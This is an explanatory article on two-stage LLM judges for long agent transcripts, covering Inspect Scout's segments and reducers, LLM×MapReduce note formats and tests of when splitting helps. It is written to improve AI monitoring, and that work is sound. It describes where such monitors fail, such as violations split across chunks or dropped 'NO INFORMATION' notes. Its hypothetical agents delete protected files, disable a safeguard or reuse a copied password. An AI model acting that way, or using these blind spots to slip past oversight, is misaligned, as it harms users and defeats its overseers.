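# Two-stage judging of long transcripts: chunk judges write notes and a final judge decides from them

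## How a two-stage judge works

Two-stage judging uses a language model to reach a verdict on a record that is too long for the model to read at once, or to read well. A program splits the record into parts. Separate model calls each read one part and write a short note on it, and a final call reads the notes and gives the verdict. Most of the design's strengths and weaknesses arise because the final call never reads the record itself.

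The method builds on the language-model judge: a language model with a prompt that asks it to assess a piece of work. The work may be a chatbot's answer, a summary, or everything an AI agent did during a task, and the assessment may be a score, a preference between two candidates or a written critique. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the ordinary case as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

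where $x$ is the work under judgment, $C$ is whatever else the judge receives (a rubric, a reference answer, some examples) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge has $x$ and $C$ and nothing more. If the decisive evidence lies elsewhere, a judge of this kind has no means of fetching it.

The most familiar use is evaluation. In Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer can add a judge that checks for reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. AISI explains that Inspect then converts the judge's result into a score and aggregates it with the evaluation's other metrics. Developers also run an agent several times on one task and let a judge pick the run to keep. Verdicts are also used in training, where, as You and colleagues note, they serve as rewards in reinforcement learning and as filters on synthetic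 data. A missed fault makes a score wrong in an evaluation. It does more harm in training, because the model is rewarded for the fault and may learn to repeat it.

All of this is manageable when the text being judged is a page or two long, but an agent's transcript can be far longer, because it records every message, tool call and tool result in the run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 received a machine learning research brief and had to deliver a finished paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times. The run generated about 13 million tokens (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word), 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. A context window (the amount of text a model can take in at one call) of a million tokens would hold about a thirteenth of the run. Sessions with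 coding agents such as Claude Code can often reach tens of millions of tokens, according to *Multi Agent*, Meridian Labs' guide for users of the transcript-analysis library Inspect Scout.

Even when a transcript fits in the context window, 2026 frontier models used as single-pass classifiers miss more in longer transcripts.

### From transcript to verdict

Take a transcript $x$ and a question about it, say whether the agent deleted files that it had no permission to delete. A program first cuts $x$ into chunks $x_1, \ldots, x_n$: contiguous parts, in their original order, each short enough for one judge. It sends every chunk to a chunk judge, along with the question and some instructions on what to write. The chunk judge returns a note $a_i$ with its findings and the evidence for them. Some systems impose a fixed format on the note, and some ask for a score or a stated confidence as well,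 which is the chunk judge's own estimate, in words or as a number, of how sure it is. The program then gathers the notes into one prompt and sends it to the final judge, whose verdict is

$$h(a_1, \ldots, a_n).$$

If $g$ is the chunk judge, then $a_i = g(x_i)$ and the two-stage procedure computes $h(g(x_1), \ldots, g(x_n))$. A single-pass judge, which reads the whole transcript in one call, computes $J(x)$. Both expressions omit $C$, which is the same in each case. The final judge still fits the formula for an ordinary judge above, with the notes in place of the work.

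If two different transcripts lead to the same notes, the final judge cannot tell them apart, however capable its model is. Suppose the user asks the agent in chunk 2 to leave a certain folder alone, and the agent clears out that folder in chunk 9. Each chunk looks ordinary on its own. The violation is a cross-chunk fact, meaning that it can be established only by combining material from two or more chunks. It can reach the final judge only if both chunk judges happen to write down their half of it.

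Splitting a transcript can help judges notice small faults. A one-line fault is easier to overlook in 600,000 tokens than in 50,000, and each chunk judge reads only 50,000. Whether this benefit outweighs the drawbacks of splitting depends on the task, and splitting has raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others.

For example, a transcript of 600,000 tokens splits into 12 chunks of 50,000. If each chunk judge writes a 500-token note, about a long paragraph or two, the final judge reads 12 × 500 = 6,000 tokens, or 1% of the original. The two stages together read 606,000 tokens plus thirteen sets of instructions, which is only slightly more than a single pass would read. The chunk judges don't depend on one another's output, so all twelve calls can run at once.

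But each chunk judge now selects the 1% of its chunk that reaches the final judge, before any model has compared that chunk with the other eleven. In the folder example, the judge of chunk 2 would have to use part of its 500 tokens to record an instruction that nobody has broken yet.

With very long transcripts, the notes can become too long for the final judge to read easily. A run of 13 million tokens, cut the same way, gives 260 chunks and 130,000 tokens of notes, more than two and a half times what any chunk judge reads. The designer could bring the notes down to 50,000 tokens by capping each one at about 190 tokens, or could instead use larger chunks or add another layer of judges to condense the notes.

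### Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout, an open-source library built by Meridian Labs and AISI, contains a working version of this design. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the library is meant for finding out why agents succeed or fail, not just how often. In Scout, a judge is called a "scanner" and a chunk is called a "segment".

Scout splits a transcript only when its messages exceed the judge model's context window, and each chunk fills up to 80% of that window, according to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*. With a 200,000-token window, a chunk can hold 160,000 tokens, so the 600,000-token transcript from the example above becomes four chunks instead of twelve. With a million-token window, it becomes one chunk and there is no second stage. The default chunk size therefore depends on how much the model can hold, not how much it can read reliably. A developer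 who prefers 50,000-token chunks can override the detected window size with 62,500.

Each segment then goes to the judge model separately, with the same prompt. The default template, which appears in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, opens by casting the model as an expert in transcript analysis. The messages follow, each with a number (M1, M2 and so on), and after them the question. The template asks for an explanation that cites message numbers, and for a last line that contains only the answer in a set form. In the worked example the question is whether an assistant refused a request. The user has asked for help breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and the assistant has declined. The judge model's response becomes a result with four fields:

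- the value, here the logical value "true";
- the answer as the model gave it, "yes";
- the explanation, a couple of sentences that point to message M2;
- the references, which link "M2" to the stored message itself.

That result is the chunk judge's note. None of its four fields states the judge's confidence, but a developer can ask for it by defining a structured answer with extra fields. The references are mainly for human reviewers, who can follow them from the explanation to the passage behind it when they doubt a finding. AISI's *Transect* (2026) warns that judges' assessments "can be wrong or misleading".

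By default, Scout leaves system messages out of the judge's prompt but keeps tool calls, tool results and the agent's recorded reasoning. System messages are the standing instructions that a developer gives an agent before the run begins. If the agent broke a rule that was in the system message, no chunk judge's prompt will contain that rule unless the developer turns system messages back on or writes the rule into the question.

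The other is that the template presents every chunk as a transcript, with markers for its beginning and end, and has no field for the chunk's position in the run. Message numbers continue from one chunk to the next, so a judge whose chunk opens at M412 could infer that something came before it, but gets no clearer sign than that. If the judges are asked whether the agent failed to finish its task, those reading the first three of four chunks may all reasonably answer yes, because the task is unfinished in the text they see.

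Scout combines those three answers with a reducer, its term for whatever turns the segment results into one. Most of its reducers are formulas. For a yes/no question the default is a logical "or", so one yes makes the verdict yes, and the agent in the last example is judged to have failed even if it finished everything in chunk 4. The "or" also makes false alarms more likely as the number of chunks grows. If a chunk judge wrongly flags 2% of faultless chunks and its errors are independent, the "or" raises a false alarm on 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of faultless transcripts with 12 chunks. For numbers the default is the mean, and for a single label the majority. For structured answers, which carry the most detail, Scout by default returns the last segment's result with some auxiliary fields merged in.

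Scout's default reducer is a language model only for free-text answers, though a developer can choose the model-based reducer for other answer types too. Scout is a two-stage judge in the full sense when it uses this reducer. It puts each segment's answer, value and explanation into a prompt and asks the model to synthesise them into one result. Developers can add their own instructions. In Meridian Labs' sample for a security review, the instructions are to put the most severe issues first, remove duplicates among overlapping findings and write a concise summary in order of severity. The sample has no instruction for segments that contradict each other.

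The reducer does not see the transcript's messages. It may read in an explanation that the agent disabled a safeguard in M412, but it can't check whether the chunk judge read that message correctly, because M412 is not in its prompt. It also can't see anything the chunk judges left out, and the standard procedure doesn't let it ask them follow-up questions. If an explanation is wrong but well written, the reducer can only compare it with the other explanations, which cover other parts of the run.

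Later releases have not changed this. Meridian Labs (2026) introduced segmentation and the reducers together in version 0.4.20, on 16 March 2026. Its release notes up to version 0.4.31, of 6 May, list no change to what the reducer receives. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for the parent framework, Inspect AI, lists fixes for Scout as late as October 2026, but none changes segmentation or the reducer.

Scout can judge the main agent and each sub-agent as separate conversations, which leaves another gap in judging runs like the 13-million-token one. It applies a reducer only within a conversation that is too long for one call, not across conversations. A main agent with three sub-agents yields up to four results, as Meridian Labs explains, and Scout returns them as a set. If one sub-agent copied a password and another used it, whoever reads the set has to connect the two.

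### Other ways to judge a long transcript

Taking the maximum of the chunk scores needs no final judge, but it reduces each note to a number, so it misses a violation split across two chunks that each look harmless. A judge with a running summary reads the chunks in order and rewrites the summary after each one, so it still has some information from chunk 2 when it reads chunk 9. However, the calls can no longer run in parallel, and any rewrite may drop a detail that later turns out to matter. A judge with tools, the main subject of the survey by You and colleagues, chooses what to search for or open next, so it can return to the source when a finding looks doubtful.

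Real systems mix these approaches. Transect, the package that Pilditch and colleagues built on top of Scout, has a component that divides a run into phases such as "benchmark construction" or "manuscript write-up". Its judges read short digests of the main agent's turns rather than the full chunks, with message and reasoning excerpts of at most 300 characters each by default, in batches of 40. After the first batch, the judge also receives the last phase label from the previous batch, which serves as a one-label running summary. Code then merges neighbouring stretches with the same label. Finally, a model writes a headline and a short summary for each phase, using the labels, a selection of the digests and some background on the task.

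Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that this economy leaves some turns with a phase label even though no judge assessed their content. When the judges' answer doesn't cover a turn, the turn inherits an earlier label, and the software records that it did. The finished timeline still shows a continuous band of labels, so a reviewer has to consult the underlying tables to learn which turns a judge classified.

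## LLM×MapReduce: a fixed format for chunk notes

Scout leaves much of a note's content to the developer. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest published account of what a note should contain. Its system answers questions about long documents rather than judging transcripts, but the two-stage design is otherwise the same. Zhou, Li and colleagues gave every chunk note the same four fields, explained the purpose of each, and measured the effect of removing the format.

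The paper's performance results are outdated. Its main tests ran on Llama3-70B, which could work with about 8,000 tokens at a time, less than a hundredth of a million-token window. The note format is less dated, and later systems reuse it.

### Map, collapse and reduce

The name comes from MapReduce, a method for processing large datasets in which many machines each handle one piece (the map step) and a further step combines their results (the reduce step). LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, had already applied the idea to long documents. Zhou and colleagues kept its three steps and changed what passes between them. With $Q$ for the question and $x_i$ for a chunk, the steps are

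$$a_i = f_{\text{map}}(x_i, Q), \qquad c_j = f_{\text{collapse}}(G_j, Q), \qquad \hat{y} = f_{\text{reduce}}(c_1, \ldots, c_K, Q).$$

The map calls act as chunk judges and write the notes $a_i$, and the reduce call acts as the final judge. All three functions are prompts to the same model, with no extra training.

The program runs the collapse step only when the notes together are too long for the final judge. It takes the notes in order and adds them to a group $G_j$ until the next note would exceed the model's limit, then starts another group. A separate model call condenses each group into a single note $c_j$ with the same four fields. If the condensed notes are still too long, the program collapses them again.

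This can compress the material heavily. The run of 13 million tokens has 260 chunks and 130,000 tokens of notes. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, the program forms groups of 100, 100 and 60 notes. If each collapsed note is again 500 tokens long, the final judge reads 1,500 tokens about the entire run. Because the groups follow the order of the text, a detail from chunk 3 can be connected to a related one from chunk 250 only in the final call, and only if both were kept when their groups of up to 100 notes were summarized.

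### What a note contains

Zhou and colleagues designed the format for two problems: cross-chunk facts, and chunks that support conflicting answers. The four fields are:

- Extracted information: the facts in the chunk that bear on the question. They give the final judge something to combine when no chunk holds the whole answer.
- Rationale: how the chunk judge got from those facts to its answer. Its purpose is to make later calls less likely to hallucinate, that is, to produce claims without support.
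- Answer: the best answer from this chunk alone, or "NO INFORMATION".
- Confidence score: a number out of 5 for how complete and reliable the information is, which the final judge uses to settle conflicts.

LongAgent, an earlier system, passes on only the chunk answers, grouping them and picking a random representative of each group. Zhou and colleagues criticise this because it can throw away important evidence. They also want to limit the length of notes, since long notes take more time to process and irrelevant content can mislead the final judge.

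Passing on only the answers from each chunk did not help in a more recent test with page images. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) describes a system that answered each question separately on chunks of up to 100 pages and then combined the candidate answers. The system scored 0.193, compared with 0.204 for a single request with the whole document. The test did not include fuller notes, so it is unclear whether adding facts and rationales would have raised the score.

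### Dropping notes with "NO INFORMATION"

When a chunk judge answers "NO INFORMATION", the program drops its note. Most chunks of a long text are irrelevant to any one question, so this rule saves a lot of space. It also removes bad guesses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) use a similar filter in *SEGMENT+* and point out that when only one note in ten holds the answer, irrelevant answers in the others can mislead a weaker model.

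But the chunk judge can only judge relevance from its own chunk. In the earlier example, the user told the agent in chunk 2 to leave a folder alone. Suppose the agent moves the folder's contents to a temporary directory, /tmp/old, in chunk 5 and deletes /tmp/old in chunk 9, and the judges must decide whether it deleted files without permission. The judge of chunk 5 sees no deletion and no rule against moving files, so "NO INFORMATION" is a reasonable answer. The final judge then reads about a protected folder and a deleted temporary directory, but no note tells it that the directory held the folder's contents.

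The map prompt, printed in full in the conference version of *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), includes a reminder that the model has only part of the text and may not be able to answer fully. This should encourage the model to report partial evidence, but it helps less with a fact that doesn't look like evidence.

The chunk judge fills in the extracted information before it gives an answer, so it may well have written down the move to /tmp/old, which the program then discards along with the empty answer. Collapse calls can also return "NO INFORMATION", and then a whole group of notes is lost.

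A gentler rule would drop a note only if its extracted information is also empty. The filter used by Shi and colleagues is close to this. It keeps any note with at least one useful piece of information, though a model still decides what counts as useful. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026) describes a system that rewrites one set of notes as it reads. Its prompt includes two instructions that would also suit a chunk judge, one to preserve "unresolved candidates, and contradictions" and one not to treat missing evidence as a negative answer.

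### Calibration by shared examples

Scores from separate calls are comparable only if every call uses the same scale. One chunk judge might give a 4 to anything plausible, while another reserves it for near-certainty. Zhou and colleagues therefore put the same principles and scored examples in every prompt. Claims that the text fully supports should score high, claims that the model infers should score in the middle, and claims unrelated to the text should score low.

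The examples use a short text about Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim "Jerry can swim" scores 5, and the claim that he will become an athlete scores 3.5. Claims that he will become a swimming athlete or that he is strong score 3, and claims that he can play chess or likes talking score 0. The collapse and reduce prompts repeat the examples, so the final judge has the same scale as the chunk judges.

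Zhou and colleagues call this calibration, but they did not check whether answers scored 4 are right more often than answers scored 3. The scale rates how well the text supports an answer. The claim that Jerry likes talking gets a 0 because the text gives no reason to believe it, though it may well be true. No example has a score between 0 and 3, and none shows a claim that the text contradicts.

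The conference version has an example of a conflict between chunks. The question is where a character called Giorgio sends another, Cartwright, to look for a cut-up newspaper. Two chunks give the rubbish as the answer, with scores of 3.5 and 4. Another chunk, which mentions newspaper stands outside some hotels, gives a newspaper stand as the answer, with a score of 1.5. The final judge correctly chooses the rubbish, but a majority vote would have done the same, so the example can't show that the scores made the difference.

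Later evidence on examples of this kind is mixed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether three worked examples improve the confidence that models state. It measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The examples helped all three models slightly on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. On TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, all three models got worse, and Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.2459 to 0.2724. Those examples came from the same datasets as the questions, so they were closer to the task than an example about Jerry is to a case about a missing newspaper.

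### Results and ablation

Zhou and colleagues tested LLM×MapReduce on nine tasks from InfiniteBench, a benchmark with inputs averaging more than 100,000 tokens. With Llama3-70B, its average score was 68.66. With the same model, LongAgent averaged 53.81, and Chain-of-Agents, which passes a running summary from chunk to chunk, averaged 15.97.

The figure for Chain-of-Agents is suspiciously low. It found a passkey hidden in the text only 9% of the time, while LongAgent scored 99% on the same task. In *DISCO*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt Chain-of-Agents from its paper and ran it and LLM×MapReduce on Qwen3-8B. LLM×MapReduce scored 48 and Chain-of-Agents scored 42 on InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions about long books. Zhou and colleagues had found scores of 82 and 28 on those questions with Llama3-70B.

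Qwen2-72B is a better test of the design because Zhou and colleagues ran the model both with and without it. The average score rose from 54.74 in a single pass to 65.97 with the design. About 70% of that gain comes from one task, looking up an entry in a long list of key-value pairs, where the score rose from 29.00 to 98.80. The gains were only 1 and 2 points on the two question-answering tasks about long books, and the score fell from 59.71 to 54.29 on finding a particular number in a long list.

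To find out how much the note format contributes, Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system and measures the loss:

| Llama3-70B with | Retrieval | English tasks | Code debugging | Number finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the full system | 99.56 | 41.23 | 62.94 | 91.43 |
| no calibration | 96.00 | 39.18 | 58.12 | 90.00 |
| no calibration and no structure | 97.14 | 25.93 | 46.45 | 56.00 |

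Removing calibration alone lowers scores by 1 to 5 points. Removing the structure as well lowers them by another 13 points on the English tasks and another 34 on number finding. These larger drops may mostly reflect the value of structure, but Zhou and colleagues never removed structure alone, so the drops measure only what structure adds when calibration is already gone. Nobody knows how free-form notes with calibrated scores would have done. The ablation also removes the whole format at once, so it can't separate the effects of the extracted facts, the rationale and the labels.

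On retrieval, by contrast, the score is 1.14 points higher when both parts are missing than when only calibration is. Scores on inconsistent scales may be worse than no scores when one chunk holds the whole answer, but the difference could equally be noise. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its output varies from run to run, and the paper gives one number per cell with no error range. The difference is too small to support an explanation.

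### Later tests of structured notes

Shi and colleagues tested removing the notes' structure on its own. Their notes have an evidence field, which contains sentences copied from the chunk, and a reasoning field, which compresses whatever else might matter. Performance fell when they replaced the structured notes with free-text answers but kept the filter, and also when they kept the structure but removed the filter. For Vicuna-7B, a small model, removing the filter hurt performance more. This is better evidence that structure helps than the ablation by Zhou and colleagues, but the free-text version passed on answers instead of evidence and reasoning, so some of the loss may come from missing content rather than the missing format.

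LLM×MapReduce also merges notes more carefully than collapse does. When the notes are too long, the program joins the evidence fields word for word and has the model rewrite only the reasoning. Copying the evidence keeps its meaning from changing before it reaches the final judge, but takes up more room.

*ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the four fields but groups parts of the text by similarity and merges notes up a tree, so it can combine related passages early even if they are far apart in the document. The paper reports that removing only the confidence score lowered performance by about 7 points on each of the two InfiniteBench tasks it used.

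The multiple-choice loss, from 85.0 to 78.0, is doubtful. According to the caption, the ablation used DeepSeek-V3, but 85.0 is GPT-4o's score in the main results, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.0. If the run without confidence scores used DeepSeek-V3, its 78.0 is one point higher than the full system's score. The loss on the open-ended questions, from 38.6 to 31.7, is more reliable because it starts from DeepSeek-V3's own score. Each task had only 100 sampled questions.

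The original system did less well in the re-test by Chen and colleagues. On InfiniteBench's two book tasks, it averaged 45.1 with Qwen3-8B and 48.8 with Qwen3-14B, while a single pass averaged 57.9 and 63.3, even with the text cut to 128,000 tokens. On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions on long texts, it tied with a single pass on the 8B model and trailed by 8 points on the 14B model. It did much better on RULER-QA, a synthetic test that combines a few facts from a very long text, scoring 72.4 with Qwen3-8B at a million tokens.

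Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival system, DISCO, so their comparison isn't neutral. But their explanation, that each chunk judge has to handle the full question in one attempt, is plausible. In DISCO, the final model instead sends the chunk readers simple lookups, such as a person's birth date, and can send more after reading the replies. DISCO averaged 64.7 on the book tasks with Qwen3-14B, before any extra training.

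The later versions of LLM×MapReduce don't settle the matter, because they are meant for writing surveys. *LLM×MapReduce-V2* (2025) reuses the idea of structured notes to condense research papers for long survey articles, and *LLM×MapReduce-V3* (Chao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates surveys interactively.

### The format as a judge's note

A judge of agent runs can use the same fields with small changes. For chunk 5 of the run with the protected folder, the note might read:

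> Question: Did the agent delete files that it had no permission to delete?
>
> Chunk: 5 of 12, messages M201 to M248.
>
> Extracted information: In M214 the agent moved everything in /project/archive to /tmp/old. The tool result in M215 confirms the move. No message in this chunk permits or forbids it.
>
> Rationale: The agent moved the files and did not delete them, but deleting /tmp/old later would destroy the archive.
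>
> Answer: The agent deleted no files in this chunk.
>
> Confidence: 5 out of 5, for this chunk only.
>
> Unresolved: Did the user restrict /project/archive? What happened to /tmp/old afterwards?

The chunk's position, the message numbers and the "unresolved" line are additions to the original format. *DocAtlas* (2026) describes a system for reading long documents that uses a similar note, which records each finding, where the model saw it and what remains unresolved. Here the "unresolved" line gives the final judge a reason to connect chunk 5 with chunks 2 and 9. The line helps only if the program keeps the note, so the rule for dropping notes has to change too.

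The confidence line needs to say that the score applies only to the chunk. Otherwise, the final judge could read a 5 as strong evidence that the agent deleted nothing in the whole run, when the chunk judge has seen only a twelfth of it. The prompt in *trajectory-judge* (2026), written for judging customer-support agents, defines confidence as the judge's estimate of the probability that its verdict is correct, from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1.0 (certainty). This is easier to check against outcomes than a score for "completeness and reliability", if the verdict is explicitly about the chunk.

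The Jerry examples need replacing as well. The new sample text could describe an agent that tries to delete a folder and gets an error. "The agent tried to delete the folder" would score 5. "The user had approved the deletion" would score 0 because the text doesn't mention approval, and "the agent deleted the folder" would presumably also score 0 because the text contradicts it. The two zeros mean very different things for a final judge, so the extracted information has to make clear whether the text contradicts a claim or doesn't mention it.

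Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, already use map and reduce to judge coding agents' runs and select training data. Their program looks for a safe place to cut each run, such as just after a tool result, so an action and its outcome usually stay together. Each chunk judge divides its chunk into subtasks and records a summary, start and end positions, and a quality score from 1 to 10 for each. The judge also receives a short memory of the run so far, which could warn the judge of chunk 5 that the archive is off limits. Because of this memory, the calls have to run in sequence. The final judge sees the scored subtasks but not the memory.

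After training on the selected data, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 43.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. It scored 34.4% with ordinary rejection sampling, which keeps runs that succeed. The 43.4% result is for the whole pipeline, including a statistical filter that discards weak runs before any chunk judge reads them. Ye and colleagues didn't test the note format separately or compare the final judge's verdicts with human ones.

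## When splitting a long text helps and when it fails: tests on six tasks

With Qwen2-72B, LLM×MapReduce did far better than a single pass on key lookup but worse on finding a number in a list. Both tasks use long lists, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Xu, Zhu and colleagues investigate when splitting helps in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025). They divide a split system's accuracy loss into three parts, then run six tasks at different chunk sizes to see when each part matters.

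### Three kinds of loss

Let $S$ be a score between 0 and 1 for a verdict, and $y^*$ the correct verdict. As before, $h$ is the final judge, and $a$ stands for all the notes that the chunk judges write. Xu and colleagues add two idealised parts: $a^*$, the best notes possible within the required format and length, and $h^*$, the best possible reader of those notes. The system's score, as a share of a perfect score, is then a product of three factors:

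$$\frac{S(h(a))}{S(y^*)} = \underbrace{\frac{S(h^*(a^*))}{S(y^*)}}_{\text{task}} \times \underbrace{\frac{S(h(a^*))}{S(h^*(a^*))}}_{\text{aggregator}} \times \underbrace{\frac{S(h(a))}{S(h(a^*))}}_{\text{model}}$$

The task factor falls below 1 when even ideal notes can't carry everything the verdict needs. The aggregator factor shows how much of those ideal notes the real final judge wastes. The model factor shows what the chunk judges' own mistakes and omissions cost. If each loss $\mathcal{L}$ is minus the logarithm of its factor, the product becomes a sum:

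$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{system}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aggregator}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$$

Here is an example with invented scores and natural logarithms:

| | Score | Factor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verdict | 1.00 | | |
| Best possible reader, ideal notes | 0.80 | 0.80 (task) | 0.22 |
| Actual final judge, ideal notes | 0.72 | 0.90 (aggregator) | 0.11 |
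| Actual final judge, actual notes | 0.54 | 0.75 (model) | 0.29 |

The factors multiply to 0.54, and the losses add up to 0.62, which is the negative natural logarithm of 0.54. Perfect chunk judges would raise the score from 0.54 to 0.72, and adding a perfect final judge would raise it to 0.80. To get past 0.80, the designer has to change the notes by making them longer, asking for different content or using larger chunks.

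For systems that lose very little, Xu and colleagues approximate the total loss by adding up the shortfalls instead of using logarithms. In the example, the shortfalls add up to 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.55, but the system loses 0.46.

The product formula holds for any numbers because the middle terms cancel, so predictions require further assumptions about how each loss behaves. The formula also takes the losses in a fixed order, so the example shows how much better notes would help the current final judge (0.18), but not how much a better final judge would help with the current notes. A stronger model might spot some of the faulty notes and gain far more than you would expect from the factor of 0.90.

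It is also sometimes unclear which loss a mistake belongs to, because the paper's definition allows two readings of "ideal notes". In the folder example, the judge of chunk 2 leaves out the user's instruction because nothing in chunk 2 makes it look important. If ideal notes are those somebody would write after reading the whole transcript, this omission is a model loss. If they are the best notes that a reader of chunk 2 alone could write, it is a task loss, and a better chunk judge won't fix it.

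### The experiments

Xu and colleagues adapted their six tasks from InfiniteBench and LongBench v2. In key lookup, the model searches randomly generated key-value pairs, and in number finding, it looks for the K-th largest or smallest integer in a list. Two other tasks consist of questions about long texts, one with open answers and one with four options. In the fifth task, the model summarises a book, and in the last, it has to identify a speaker whose name is hidden in a dialogue script with many characters.

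The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-72B. In each run, one model served as both chunk judge and final judge. The texts ran to 128,000 tokens and the chunks from 1,000 to 64,000, without overlap (an overlap of 1,000 tokens brought no consistent gain). For two models, the paper gives both single-pass and split scores on all six tasks at 128,000 tokens. The split columns show the lowest and highest score across seven chunk sizes:

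| Task | GPT-4o mini, single pass | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 70B, single pass | Llama 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lookup | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Number finding | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple choice | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summaries | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
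| Masked speaker | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

On key lookup, chunk size made almost no difference, so Xu and colleagues class it as a task with negligible losses of every kind. That is fair for the split system, but Llama 70B found only 15% of the values when it read the whole text in a single pass, so splitting helped it more on this task than on any other. GPT-4o found every value in a single pass, so splitting could not improve its score.

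Splitting also helped with number finding, questions and summaries, but very unevenly. On number finding, both models did much better at every chunk size. They also beat GPT-4o, the stronger model, which scored 0.33 in a single pass. On open questions, Llama 70B beat its own single pass at only one of the seven chunk sizes, 16,000 tokens. For GPT-4o mini's summaries, the best chunk size raised the score for word overlap with a reference summary by a negligible 0.02.

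The top of each range overstates the benefit of splitting, since a designer doesn't know the best chunk size in advance. Xu and colleagues suggest trying every size on a few texts and keeping the best one. For open questions, five texts per size were enough to find the best size for all three models they report. With three texts, the method chose 2,000-token chunks for Llama 70B, and that size scored 0.55, slightly worse than not splitting.

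Splitting the script did not help Llama 70B identify a masked speaker, and small chunks made it much worse. The model scored 0.18 in a single pass, 0.17 with the text in two halves, and 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens. The drop would make sense if the clues lie in how the other characters talk to and about the speaker over the whole script. But because the single pass was already wrong more than 80% of the time, the task leaves little room to see how much harm splitting does.

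None of these experiments measures the three losses directly. Xu and colleagues infer the model loss from how scores change with chunk size, and the dependence between chunks from how much the split system's results differ from the single pass. The second inference is unreliable whenever the single pass is wrong. On key lookup, for example, Llama 70B's split results differ greatly from its single-pass results, even though each lookup needs only one chunk. For a direct test, people could write ideal notes for a few dozen texts and give them to the final judge. The result would correspond to the 0.72 in the worked example.

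### Asking the chunk judges a different question

Some of the loss from splitting comes from giving the chunk judges the wrong question. Suppose one chunk holds the numbers 2, 9 and 14, another holds 3, 7 and 20, and the task is to find the second-smallest number overall. If each chunk judge answers that question for its own chunk, the notes contain 9 and 7. The final judge can't recover the right answer, 3, from those notes.

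Asking each chunk judge for the two smallest numbers in its chunk fixes this. The notes then contain 2, 9, 3 and 7, and the final judge can pick out 3. This works for any list because only one number in the list is smaller than the answer, so the answer must be among the two smallest in its chunk. For the tenth-smallest number, each chunk judge has to return ten numbers. For the median, it would have to return its entire chunk, and the notes would be as long as the list.

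In Xu and colleagues' system, a separate model call, the planner, makes this change. It turns the original prompt into two new ones, one for the chunk judges and one for the final judge. It then revises the prompts once, using some held-out cases that the system got wrong. On number finding and the multiple-choice questions, the planner's prompts worked clearly better than simple prompts that have each chunk judge solve the problem for its own chunk.

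By Xu and colleagues' definitions, at least part of this improvement is a smaller task loss, although they count it as a smaller aggregator loss. This is because the planner changed what the notes contain as well as how the final judge reads them. With only one number per chunk in the notes, even the best possible final judge would have failed on the example above.

A planner can also make results worse. One multiple-choice question is about how users most likely plan to dress for a master's graduation. The planner's prompt instructs each chunk judge to concentrate on just one of the four options. Its prompt for the final judge requests an overview of the most popular trends but doesn't include an instruction to choose between A, B, C and D.

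A question about an agent's run needs the same rewriting. For example, the final judge should answer "Did the agent delete files without permission?" The chunk judges should list every file deletion or move in their chunk, and every instruction about files, even if it doesn't seem to matter yet.

### The length at which splitting wins

Xu and colleagues also argue that splitting must win once a text is long enough. Their proposition makes two assumptions about a text of length $T$:

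- The single reader's loss grows faster than in proportion to $T$, so that the loss divided by $T$ rises without limit.
- Each chunk has a fixed size and adds at most a constant amount of loss, including its share of the cost of combining the notes.

The number of chunks is proportional to $T$, so by the second assumption the split system's loss is at most proportional to $T$. The single reader's loss grows faster than $T$, so beyond some length $T_0$ splitting is better, even if the chunk judges are weaker models than the single reader.

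Splitting may take the lead only when both systems already score poorly. For example, let $T$ be the length in units of 10,000 tokens, and suppose the single reader's loss is $0.002\,T^2$ and the split system's is $0.05\,T$. The losses are equal at $T = 25$, or 250,000 tokens, where both are 1.25 and both systems score about 0.29. Splitting leads beyond that length only because its performance declines more slowly. If the single reader's loss were $0.04\,T$ instead, splitting would never take the lead.

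The first assumption fits part of the data. Llama 70B's score on key lookup fell from 0.91 at 64,000 tokens to 0.15 at 128,000, so doubling the length multiplied its loss by 20. On number finding, GPT-4o's loss relative to its score on 1,000-token lists rose from 0.22 to 0.71 over the same doubling. But both declines happen just below the models' 128,000-token limit, and GPT-4o's score on key lookup stayed perfect. Both models are also from 2024. According to *Beyond Context Length* (2026), current models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra accept up to a million tokens.

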